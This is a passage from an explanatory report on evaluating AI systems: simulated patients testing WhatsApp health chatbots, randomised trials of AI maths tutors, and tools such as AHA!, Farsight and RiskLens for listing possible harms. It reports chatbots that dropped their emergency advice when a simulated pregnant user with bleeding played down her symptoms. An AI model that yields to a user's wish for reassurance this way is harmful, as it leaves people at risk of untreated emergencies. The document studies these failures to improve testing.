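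Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for these cases with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they often left out its good recommendations and scored below many of the AI systems working alone. They would have outscored GPT-5.4 if they had added all of its appropriate suggestions. A lack of medical training therefore doesn't explain all of the loss that Bean and colleagues saw between a model's knowledge and a person's decision.

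### Three WhatsApp chatbots

The strongest argument for simulation comes from places where doctors are hardest to reach. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three WhatsApp chatbots. One supports teachers and parents in South Africa worried about a child's hearing. Another coaches women in Kenya on diabetes and diet, including during pregnancy. The third screens people in India for a breathing-rehabilitation programme, and many of them live where no clinic offers one.

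Each simulated user combined a persona with a scenario. The persona might be a parent who cannot afford a day off work, and the scenario might be that their child has an ear infection and now has a fever and a stiff neck. Local staff checked both against samples of real conversations. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the user's side of the conversation, for up to ten turns, in the mix of languages that local people type. It also graded the chatbot's replies against criteria that local experts had set. Over several rounds, the simulated users exchanged more than 5,000 turns with the chatbots, and the teams revised the chatbots after each round.

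The most serious failure was that the chatbots recognised an emergency but withdrew their advice when the user played down the symptoms. A simulated woman who was 18 weeks pregnant reported bleeding, and the chatbot told her to get help. She answered that the bleeding had followed sex and had stopped, so surely it was fine. Neither detail was a reason to think she was safe, but the chatbot replied that such light spotting was usually not a problem. Before it was revised, the Kenyan chatbot kept its emergency advice in only 2 of 9 scenarios in which the user played down the symptoms. After the revisions, it did so in all of them, whether it ran on ChatGPT or on MedGemma, an open medical model. In the bleeding case, it now kept its advice through six objections in a row, including that her partner was at work and that spotting was common according to the internet.

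Some failures came from the software around the model rather than from the model's medical judgement. The software ended a session whenever the user sent a polite acknowledgement such as "thanks", even if an urgent concern was still open. In another case, it closed the session after referring a woman to a clinician, so her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, went to the main menu. Rewriting the model's instructions did not fix these faults, so the Kenyan team had to change the software.

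Without simulated patients, a deployer would probably have struggled to discover that the chatbot backed down. Users who hope to hear that nothing is wrong will be pleased when the chatbot agrees, so the failure would raise satisfaction scores. A deployer could hardly ask women with bleeding to test the chatbot. Each simulated round took a few hours, while Mittal and colleagues estimate that a manual one would have taken weeks or months.

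Other scores improved too. In South Africa, the ChatGPT version of the chatbot communicated clearly enough in 97% of scenarios, up from 42%, and the MedGemma version in 95%, up from 26%. In Kenya, the ChatGPT version stayed on topic in 95% of scenarios, up from 40%, and the MedGemma version in 98%, up from 53%. The Indian chatbots classified 92% of cases correctly, up from 86%, and wrong enrollments fell from four to none.

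These gains are less certain than they appear. The number of scenarios grew from 15 to 55 in Kenya and from 19 to 37 in South Africa, so the first and last rounds are not directly comparable. In the first three Kenyan rounds, the chatbot carried over its memory from one simulated user to the next, and addressed a farmer as a woman who had just given birth. One clinician in each country set the correct answers. In Kenya, the evaluators and the clinical lead disagreed about how serious an error about vaginal bleeding was. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge all this, and add that real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones. The two lead authors work for UserTrace, the company behind the tool.

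One of the failures also persisted after the revisions. In the suspected meningitis case, the South African chatbot stopped reassuring the parent but never advised anything more urgent than a visit to a clinic or pharmacy "soon". Because some of the chatbots were already in use, patients could have encountered some of these failures before the simulation revealed them.

### Simulated users are easier to help than real ones

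Simulated users are too agreeable by default, so Mittal and colleagues had to script the resistance. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated users cooperated too readily, wrote in a uniform style and showed little of the frustration or vagueness of real customers. This "easy mode" raised the tested AI agents' success rates above those they achieved with people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones in 16 fields and likewise warns that simulation can make a chatbot look better than it is.

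The errors do not all run in the same direction. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete online shopping tasks with the help of an AI agent. They sorted 18 tasks into six levels of difficulty, according to how often a simulated user had succeeded in five attempts. For each level *i*, they compared the success rate with people, *h*, and with simulated users, *s*, and averaged the gaps:

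$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i \, |h_i - s_i|$$

where *w* is the share of the human attempts made at that level. For American participants the error was 15.1 points. On tasks where the simulated users always failed, people succeeded 30.8% of the time, and on tasks where the simulated users succeeded 60% of the time, people managed 39.0%. Part of the first gap is probably luck, because a task that fails five times may well succeed on the sixth. Luck is a poorer explanation for the second.

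Most of this doesn't show in the overall averages. With equal numbers of tasks at each level, the simulated users' average was 50% by construction, and the American participants' was 45.2%. Averages hide errors in silicon samples in the same way. The results also depend on the choice of simulator. Replacing only the model that played the user raised the agent's success rate on the full set of tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

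Simulated users also represent some people worse than others. The calibration error was 11.7 points for white Americans who speak Standard American English and 20.3 for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 for the Standard English speakers and 18.9 for Indians. These figures come from shopping tasks with an older agent, GPT-4o, so they do not carry over to medicine. But simulators may badly imitate many of the people who use health chatbots for underserved communities, which is a good reason to use local staff and real conversations, as Mittal and colleagues did.

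Simulated users may also know more than real users. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and had models write the user's next message. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One simulator, based on a GPT-6 model, objected after 27.1% of each. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant had endorsed a belief that a grading model judged false, about 12% of real users objected, compared with 58% of simulated users.

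In a medical test, such a simulator could make the chatbot look safer than it is. Suppose a patient writes that a swollen calf is probably a pulled muscle, and the chatbot wrongly agrees. A real patient will usually accept that, but a simulated one may object and prompt the chatbot to correct itself. Huang studied general conversations and used language models to label them. Two Claude models responded to challenges and endorsements more like people do, but they objected far too often overall, so deployers would need to check the simulator they use.

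Researchers can make simulated patients deliberately difficult. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients who forget dates, ramble, panic or hide their drinking. A second component checks each message against the patient's record so that confusion does not turn into invented symptoms. With these patients, the diagnostic accuracy of seven open-weight models fell by 15 to 25 points, and conversations became 34% to 55% longer. A physician and a nurse rated the conversations as realistic, but Liu and colleagues point out that judging conversations one at a time can miss patterns that appear only across many of them, such as every patient being confused in the same way. The drop in accuracy was also much smaller than the gap in the Oxford trial, where people scored 60 points lower than the models at naming conditions. The comparison is rough because the models and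 cases differed, but simulated confusion may capture only part of what goes wrong when real people use chatbots.

### What a clean test is worth

A failure in a simulated conversation is strong evidence even if the simulator is crude. If a chatbot tells a simulated pregnant patient that her bleeding is usually not a problem, the deployer knows it can give that answer. The only remaining doubt is whether a real patient would write what the simulated one wrote, and a local nurse can judge that.

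A run without failures is much weaker evidence that patients will be safe. Suppose that a chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of conversations. The chance that it gets through *n* independent conversations without failing is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A chatbot that fails in 28% of conversations has about a 5% chance of getting through nine of them without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 conversations without a failure.

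Even then, the result would apply only to patients who behave like the simulated ones. As with a silicon sample, a bigger test does not fix this. Finding out how far real patients differ requires watching real people use the chatbot. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Ferrera and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 patients before their clinic appointments. Supervisors followed every conversation live and never had to stop one. By the same arithmetic, a problem serious enough to require stopping could still occur in about 3% of conversations.

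## AI tutors that raised practice scores and lowered exam scores

A tutoring chatbot can harm a pupil by giving a correct answer. A pupil who asks for help with a practice problem needs to learn to solve the next one, and the answer itself is of little use because the teacher already has it. By contrast, someone who asks a health chatbot about a swollen calf does need the correct answer.

Schools have good reason to want AI tutors. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites research in which structured tutoring by people raised test scores by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores are spread). That is about three times the median effect in education trials. Few schools can give every pupil a human tutor, but a chatbot is cheap and available at any hour.

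### An experiment in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) tested two AI tutors on nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books, laptops or AI, in which every problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

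The three groups differed only in the practice period. The control group had textbooks and notes. The second group had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran GPT-4 with instructions to tutor the pupil through the problem. The third had GPT Tutor, which added more detailed instructions and material from teachers to the same model. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to the groups and hired independent graders. The scores below are out of 100 and are adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

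| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores roughly unchanged. The size of the loss with GPT Base is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 10 points, and a simpler, preregistered comparison gave a loss of 3.5 points. But in both analyses, the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

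### Why the pupils learned less

Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". The pupils' most common opening message was "what is the answer?", which made up 31% of first messages. The practice period was meant to make pupils recall a method, try it and notice when it fails, as they must when solving a problem alone. Copying a solution skips these steps.

Faulty methods picked up from GPT Base don't seem to explain the lower exam scores, although it was often wrong. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tests this explanation. If pupils had learned faulty methods, they should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong through bad reasoning. Bad reasoning sharply reduced practice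 scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic slips reduced practice scores about as much, although pupils could have caught them fairly easily, which suggests they were copying without reading closely.

This is good evidence for the crutch explanation, but not proof. In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss on problems that GPT Base always solved correctly is 3.5 points, give or take about 5. The best estimate is that roughly two-thirds of the loss would have occurred even if every answer had been right, but the data are also compatible with no loss in that case.

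A current model would solve nearly all of these problems, so it would give pupils fewer wrong answers, but it would also make copying more rewarding.

### What the hints changed

In one GPT Tutor problem, pupils had to find the line that passes through the point (-2, 3) and is parallel to 2x - 3y + 5 = 0. Teachers supplied the model with the solution, 2x - 3y + 13 = 0, the steps leading to it, and a likely mistake, which was reading the slope as 2 instead of 2/3. Its instructions required the model to ask for the pupil's own work first and then give as small a hint as possible, such as a question about the slopes of parallel lines. It could confirm a correct answer but never provide the full solution.

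Pupils used this version differently. They spent 13% more time with it than pupils spent with GPT Base, and by the fourth session their most common opening message was an attempt at the answer.

The hints removed most of the loss, and possibly all of it. The GPT Tutor group scored 0.4 points below the control group on the exam, with an interval from about 3 points below to 2 above. But the hints produced no detectable exam gain, even though practice scores had more than doubled. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in two ways, because it had the correct solutions and it withheld them from pupils, so the experiment can't show which difference protected them. Teachers also had to write solutions and likely mistakes for every problem GPT Tutor covered.

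### How the harmful version would have passed a pilot

A school trying out GPT Base would probably have looked at practice scores, which rose by almost half. It would also have seen the gap between stronger and weaker pupils narrow during practice, though the gap did not narrow significantly in the exam. Final marks might have looked better too, because practice and exam both counted towards pupils' grades. With equal weighting, the GPT Base group would have averaged 34 and the control group 30.

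Asking the pupils would not have revealed the harm. In surveys after each exam, those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or performed worse than the control group. They were willing to give up about two more minutes of exam time than the control group in exchange for AI help. Pupils with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam.

The researchers found the loss only because they tested what pupils could do without the tool, which is the outcome a school cares about, and compared the results with a control group's. A teacher who saw only the score of 26.7 might have concluded that the exam was hard.

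### Trials that found gains

Contractor and Reyes got a different result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the sessions allowed AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the gain was 3.9 points (0.21 SD), though the evidence for it was weaker. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, but more of the AI group admitted to breaking them on the first. Leaving those students out reduces the first gain to 0.15 SD.

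How the students used the chatbot may explain the gain. Of those who used it, 61% worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work. The essays by that 9% were far better than the control group's in the first session, but no better a week later, when the students wrote without AI. In Contractor and Reyes's model, students who have AI write their essay can no longer improve it by knowing more, so they have less reason to read. The evidence for this is thin, because the 9% is fewer than ten people and the students chose how to use the tool.

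Students in both experiments could benefit from doing well on the assisted work as well as on the test, so incentives alone probably don't explain why the pupils in Turkey did worse and the undergraduates did better. Age might matter, and so might the task. Students can learn about gene editing by reading a clear explanation, but reading a solved equation teaches them much less than solving one.

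*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) also found gains, this time from tools that teachers had designed themselves. The trial included 7,200 students, and two of its researchers also worked on the Turkish study. Instructors built whatever they thought would help their own classes, including practice tutors, role-plays and coaches that answered with questions. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 SD when they compared students. The intervals are wide, with lower ends at 0.02 and 0.06, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked. Course evaluations did not improve, so a university that judged the tools by them would have missed the benefit, just as a pupil survey would have missed the harm in Turkey.

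AI tutors can also match human tutors in some settings. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors and people teaching one-to-one by video call produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an American graduate school admission test.

### Where the evidence agrees

In the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University draw on a collection of 1,686 papers relevant to schools. Only 52 met the team's standard for testing cause and effect. Schwartz reported on the review for Education Week that November in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026).

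Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use consistently improves learning. Their summaries of individual trials show how mixed the results are:

- In Sierra Leone, 1,423 pupils used an AI tutor in half their maths lessons for eight weeks, in pairs and under a teacher's direction. Their scores rose by 0.258 SD, with larger gains for pupils who were already stronger.
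- In the United States, an AI tutor that gave 6,997 pupils hints and explanations slowed their practice and produced no overall gain on a later test.
- Cao and colleagues found that American college students who got the answer and an explanation at once scored higher than those who had to work through hints first. This is the reverse of what the Turkish result would suggest, so withholding answers is not a dependable safeguard by itself.
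- In England, 14- and 15-year-olds preferred a chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful, but learned least when they used the chatbot alone.

The studies agree most clearly that good work done with AI is weak evidence of what a student can do without it. According to *AI is in nearly every classroom*, a 2026 report on digital education by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, similarly found that gains often disappear and sometimes reverse once students lose access.

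Pooling more studies may not settle the remaining questions. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in analyses that pooled earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 had reached a positive conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with the mixed results of the stronger trials.

### What happens after months or years

Nobody knows whether the gains or the losses last. The Turkish pupils sat each exam minutes after practising, and Contractor and Reyes waited only a week. In Barcaui's study, one of the longer follow-ups that Walker and colleagues describe, 85 Brazilian undergraduates took a surprise test 45 days after preparing a presentation. Those who had used ChatGPT scored lower, but they had also prepared for 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others, so the loss may simply reflect less study.

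Records from a maths platform suggest that the problem may have spread beyond experiments. According to FutureEd, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a 2026 working paper by Rismanchian and colleagues, analysed 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT's release, older students began to spend less time on text problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests of what they had retained, their odds of answering text problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. Other changes after 2022 could have contributed, but only if they affected text problems more than graph problems.

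Adults can also fail to learn a skill because AI does the task for them. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which software developers used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library and then scored substantially worse on a test taken without AI. In another study they cite, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps people need some expertise before they can learn from a finished draft.

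There is less evidence that AI makes people lose skills they already have. Bastani and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator advised pilots in 2013 to fly by hand more often because reliance on autopilot could erode their skills. For generative AI, the closest evidence is from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026). In randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, AI help improved performance at first, but people then did worse without it and gave up more readily. Liu suggests that they had come to expect immediate answers. However, a drop in effort soon after losing a tool could be temporary, and doesn't show that anyone has forgotten how to do the task.

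### Who bears the cost

Pupils bear most of the harm, and they may not notice it, because they need some understanding of a topic to judge how well they understand it. A patient can sometimes spot a false diagnosis in a scribe's note, but a pupil who copies a correct solution has no error to notice. Pupils can even be harmed by AI they never use. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Sungu and colleagues in which 193 Turkish teachers got a chatbot for preparing lessons and other tasks. Their pupils became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the chatbot. Test scores did not change on average, but they fell among pupils of lower-performing teachers.

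Teachers are likely to discover the loss later, at an exam or when the next topic depends on the last one, and then have to reteach the material. AI can also hide the usual warning signs. Li and colleagues interviewed the 25 instructors who had used AI in their trial. Six described changes in how students sought human help, and one of those six reported fewer emails and visits to office hours. But four instructors had used the chat logs to find out where students were getting stuck.

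## Tools that help teams list possible harms

A teacher who saw GPT Base before the Turkish trial might well have guessed that pupils would just ask it for the answers. Several methods aim to help teams make such guesses while a design is still easy to change. The simplest require only a meeting. Newer ones use a language model to list possible harms, or search records of past failures for those involving products similar to the planned one.

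### Imagining that the project has failed

In a premortem, a method that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its plan has gone badly wrong. Each member writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, and they read the reasons out in turn. The team then groups the reasons into themes and revises the plan. For the asylum tool, the team might imagine that, a year after launch, a judge finds that a summary left out a threat to the claimant's life. People who hesitate to criticise a popular plan may find it easier to explain a failure that everyone has agreed to assume.

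The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its reputation suggests. Klein wrote in 2007 that a 1989 study had found people were 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for outcomes when they imagined that the event had already happened. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study did not assess the quality of the reasons. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, but it doesn't show that the students found the plan's real flaws. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) note that few controlled, randomised experiments have tested methods of this kind.

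Consequence scanning, which the British think tank Doteveryone published in 2019, is a similar meeting that also covers good outcomes. The team lists the intended and unintended consequences of a product, then decides which to encourage and which to prevent.

Both methods depend on who takes part. A team of software engineers may never think of the receptionist who books a patient's tests.

### AHA! and its grid of people and failures

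Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, tried to widen the search by working through combinations of people and failures. Their method has six steps:

1. The team describes the planned system, such as software that decides whether a job applicant is qualified.
2. A language model lists the people and organisations that the system could affect, including indirect ones such as the applicant's family. These stakeholders become the rows of a grid, and the team can edit them.
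3. The team chooses problematic behaviours, such as rejecting a qualified applicant or accepting an unqualified one. These become the columns.
4. For each cell, the software writes a vignette, a short unfinished story that puts the reader in the stakeholder's place. In one, the reader uses a social media site that wrongly labels a post as toxic, and the text breaks off at "you may be harmed because".
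5. Crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay, complete the story three times, and so does the model.
6. The team reviews the answers.

Crowd workers seemed to engage more deeply with vignettes that used the wording "imagine you are" than with ones about somebody else. When a vignette didn't say what would happen after the system made its decision, both people and the model tended to describe bad uses of the system instead of harmful consequences.

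Buçinca and colleagues tried the method on five scenarios: hiring, loan applications, moderating social media posts, checking employees' emails for toxic language, and diagnosing disease. Together, 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, then a leading model, produced 4,113 descriptions of harm. The researchers judged 7% of these meaningless, usually because they made no sense in context. The team had to reject and replace about 40% of the crowd workers' responses.

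The choice of columns affected which harms came up. Answers about missed toxic content more often described social groups being demeaned, while answers about false accusations more often described lost jobs and opportunities. A team that thinks only about false accusations would therefore overlook some kinds of harm.

Combining the crowd's answers with GPT-3's also produced more variety. In the email scenario, each source came up with about 14 kinds of harm per stakeholder, and together they came up with 19. But the combined set had twice as many answers, so asking either source six times instead of three might have produced some of the same gain.

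In interviews, nine professionals who work on responsible AI each found plausible harms they thought they would have missed. One had not considered the human moderators who read toxic posts all day. They also saw a new problem, which was that someone would have to read all the answers, an average of more than 800 for each of the five scenarios. One interviewee said the real work might become "filtering out what are the actionable harms".

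Some people wanted AHA! to score each harm for severity. Buçinca and colleagues advise caution because a score depends on whose values it reflects. They recommend that a team first think of harms on its own and then use AHA! as a check, since a team that starts with the tool's list may simply paste it into a form.

### The same grid for an AI scribe

All five scenarios involved classification, in which a system gives a yes-or-no answer and can be wrong in only two ways. An AI scribe writes prose, so its grid needs different columns, including one for the scribe working as intended, because AHA!'s columns cover only faults. A school that used AHA!'s columns for GPT Base would have listed the effects of wrong answers but could have missed the harm that correct answers do to a pupil who copies them.

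| Who | The scribe leaves something out | The scribe records something false | The scribe works as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Never asks for a repeat prescription, because the note omits the instruction | Carries a false diagnosis from clinic to clinic | Keeps back a sensitive fact because software is listening |
| Doctor who signs | Forgets a follow-up call that the patient expects | Faces a complaint about an examination that never happened | Gradually stops reading drafts closely |
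| Next clinician | Prescribes a drug that has already failed | Withholds aspirin during a heart attack because of an invented allergy | Has to find one important fact in a longer note |
| Receptionist | Books no heart tracing, because the note doesn't mention one | Books no heart tracing, because the note says it is done | Has more bookings to handle if doctors see more patients |

Some of these entries resemble documented errors, such as the note that wrongly recorded a heart tracing as done, and others are guesses. The receptionist's row shows why indirect stakeholders are worth including. Two different faults lead to the same missed test, and a receptionist who saw the patient leave without booking might be the first to notice.

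A grid of twelve cells is easy to read, but even this one would produce 72 answers at AHA!'s rate of six per cell. It also doesn't show which harms are likely. Engineers' hazard analysis methods, such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), examine in more detail how a fault arises and what might stop it.

When a model completes a vignette as a patient, its answer is not evidence of what patients think, and synthetic respondents have the same weakness. This matters less when a team is listing possible harms, as long as the team treats the answer as a suggestion to check.

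### A warning beside the prompt

Many people who build AI applications never do a formal exercise to list possible harms. For *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) first spoke to ten Google employees who wrote prompts, the instructions that turn a general model into a translator or a summariser. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing prompts.

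Farsight therefore displays its warnings next to the prompt. An alert symbol opens a sidebar with news reports of AI incidents whose text resembles the prompt, along with a language model's suggestions of possible uses and harms. Another click opens a tree that branches from uses to stakeholders to harms, which the user can edit or extend. For a toxicity classifier, for example, Farsight sometimes suggested that a human resources department might use it to screen job applicants. One participant then reasoned that a biased classifier could undermine the company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff.

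Wang and colleagues recruited 42 people who had experience writing prompts to test whether people learned anything from the tool. Participants first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser without help. Each then examined the toxicity classifier with one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a document that combined existing guidance. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

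Participants listed an average of 2.4 more harms after using Farsight and 3.0 more after using Farsight Lite, while the group with the document listed slightly fewer. Many participants also began to think about particular users and situations instead of the model's technical faults. But participants wrote the second list less than an hour after the first, so the study can't show whether these changes last.

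It is also unclear whether the extra harms were worth listing. Seven raters, four of them from the research team, scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and the average scores did not change significantly. But agreement between the raters was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Ratings this noisy could easily have hidden a real change in quality.

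Participants also disagreed about what counts as a harm. Farsight suggested that pupils without access to a maths tutoring app might feel left behind. Some participants thought this was important, while others objected that an app could not harm people who didn't use it.

### Matching a product to past failures

Participants liked Farsight's incident reports less than its other features, partly because the reports often had little to do with their prompts. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) is designed to find more relevant ones. The researchers collected 2,034 incidents from a public repository and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. They used the language model GPT-4o to describe each incident and product by eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users.

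RiskLens compares a product with an incident by adding points for each feature they share. A shared type of technology adds 1.18 points, a shared field adds 1.06, and a shared way of interacting with the user adds 0.49. Similar wording in the two descriptions adds at most 0.50. RiskLens then uses a fixed adjustment and a formula to convert the total into a score between 0 and 1, and shows the user the five incidents with the highest scores. A language model describes how the new product might fail in a similar way and suggests precautions.

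A useful match can come from another field. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, RiskLens recommended an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A search by wording alone suggested a dispute over the images that Adobe used to train its Firefly model.

Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 products that were not in RiskLens's training data. They paired the five recommendations from each method by rank and removed pairs in which both recommendations were the same, which left 246. The judge preferred the RiskLens incident in 212 of them, or 86.2%.

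The judge was GPT-4o, which had also produced the training data by rating 50,000 pairs of products and incidents for relevance. RiskLens learned its points by trying to reproduce those ratings, so the 86.2% partly reflects how well it learned GPT-4o's preferences. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and a second verified the judgements, which matched GPT-4o's on 86%. This makes the result more credible, but the check was small and involved nobody outside the team.

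Tang and colleagues later added 13 features users had asked for, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. The preference rate rose to 91.4%, but they had also told the judge to consider many of the same things, so the two rates are not comparable.

In a separate study, 21 people with experience of AI drew up plans for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens and then revised their plans. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and completeness. The study had no control group, and people who spend up to two hours thinking about a product's risks might well prefer their later plan even if they had not used RiskLens.

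Even a perfect matching system can only help when there is a precedent to find. An airline planning a chatbot for fare questions could learn from Air Canada's case. Christopher Pelkey's family would have struggled to find a ruling on a video like theirs, because their case was the first of its kind in Arizona. A grid with a row for the defendant might have helped them more.

### Causes that people rarely name

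A team can also take columns for its grid from reported incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) sorts what went wrong in 499 reported incidents into 14 kinds of failure, and an incident could involve more than one.

| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | A developer trains a model on people's data without their consent |
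| Development and testing | 118 | A model states a falsehood as fact |
| Release | 9 | A developer doesn't explain what the system cannot do |
| Use | 301 | A lawyer files generated text without checking it |

The figure for use is so high largely because 198 incidents involved deliberate misuse. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, which is a good reason for a grid's rows to include people other than users.

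The coders classed only six incidents as "unanticipated use", meaning that a developer had failed to foresee a plausible use of the system. This low count is weak evidence that surprises are rare, because the coders had only public reports, which seldom reveal what a developer had considered. Both databases also define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up slowly, and would probably never include a class that learns a little less each week.

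Members of the public also overlook some of these causes. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, describes a study in which 960 people in the United States each read about a fictional chatbot in an everyday situation, such as planning a nut-free dinner for a friend with an allergy. About half were told only the chatbot's purpose and had to say what might go wrong. The most common answers were poor-quality output (27.8%) and made-up information (26.7%). Very few people mentioned how developers collect data or developers' failure to explain a system's limits.

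These are faults that users can see for themselves, and 93% of the participants used generative AI. Those who didn't use it were more likely to bring up data collection, so a team may benefit from inviting a few non-users. The participants had volunteered for an online survey about generative AI and don't represent the whole country.

The other half read about a specific failure and rated how likely it was. Everyone who read about pupils using the chatbot to write their essays rated this very likely. People may recognise a failure they wouldn't have thought of themselves, which is the best argument for giving a team a list of possible harms instead of asking it to write one from scratch.

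*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) starts from the causes of harm. It keeps AHA!'s rows and vignettes but uses five sources of bias as columns. One is training data that leaves out part of the population. Another is using a system for something it was not built for, such as when a tool meant to assist with decisions starts making them. A developer who knows which source people associate with a harm can try to address the harm at that source.

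The researchers tested ECHO on hiring and disease diagnosis, using 40 vignettes. The 251 participants were students, mostly in computer science, who first attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. Each student read two vignettes and chose up to two harms for the stakeholder from a fixed list. GPT-4 answered the same questions. The associations varied with the stakeholder and the field, but they show only which harms people perceived as likely. Only about 12 or 13 students read each vignette, so the results are a rough guide even to those perceptions, and a fixed list cannot reveal previously unidentified harms.

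Language models also miss some kinds of harm. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, gave models 514 descriptions of AI technologies from news articles and compared the harms the models wrote with those in the news. Economic harms made up 24.5% of GPT-4's answers but 9.9% of the harms in the news. None of GPT-4's answers covered the difficulty of telling generated content from real content, which accounted for 1.9% of the news sample. Each model wrote only one harm per description, so GPT-4 might have included this one if asked for several.

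The same study suggests why long lists are so hard to review. Four models together wrote more than 1,900 negative impacts, and the researchers rated none of them implausible. Asking whether each harm could happen will therefore not shorten a list much.

### Whether the lists predict or prevent harm

The studies of AHA!, Farsight, RiskLens and ECHO measured how many harms people listed, how varied or relevant they were, and what users thought of the tools. None followed a product after launch to see which of the listed harms occurred. RiskLens uses real failures, but from other products.

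There is also little evidence that listing harms changes decisions. After using Farsight, one of the 42 participants said they would rethink whether the application was worth developing. Others thought of precautions, such as letting people appeal if the classifier removed their posts. But the researchers had assigned the application as an exercise, so no participant was deciding whether to cancel a real launch. Some of the professionals who reviewed AHA! hoped that a long list might persuade executives to pay for safety work.

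A team can list a harm and still learn little about it. The Home Office's evaluation named over-reliance on its asylum tool as a possible harm, but the pilot did not measure how often caseworkers would accept a faulty summary. The ministry needed to test for this and decide what result would delay the launch.

Researchers could test whether a tool predicts harms by applying it to products that launched several years ago. They would give the tool only what the team knew at the time and compare its list with what later went wrong. The language model would have to predate the incidents, because otherwise its training data might include them. The researchers would also need to limit the length of the list, because 800 suggestions would probably include most of the later failures. To test whether a tool affects decisions, a company could randomly assign some of its projects to use it and compare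 how often the design or launch date changed in each group.

### Harms that nobody lists

A more basic objection is that nobody can list every harm, least of all for a system that people can use for almost anything. The researchers who surveyed 960 people ran into this problem. One of their expert advisers could not say when a use of a general-purpose chatbot would count as unanticipated. They concluded that without specified uses, the range of risks is "extremely difficult to anticipate".

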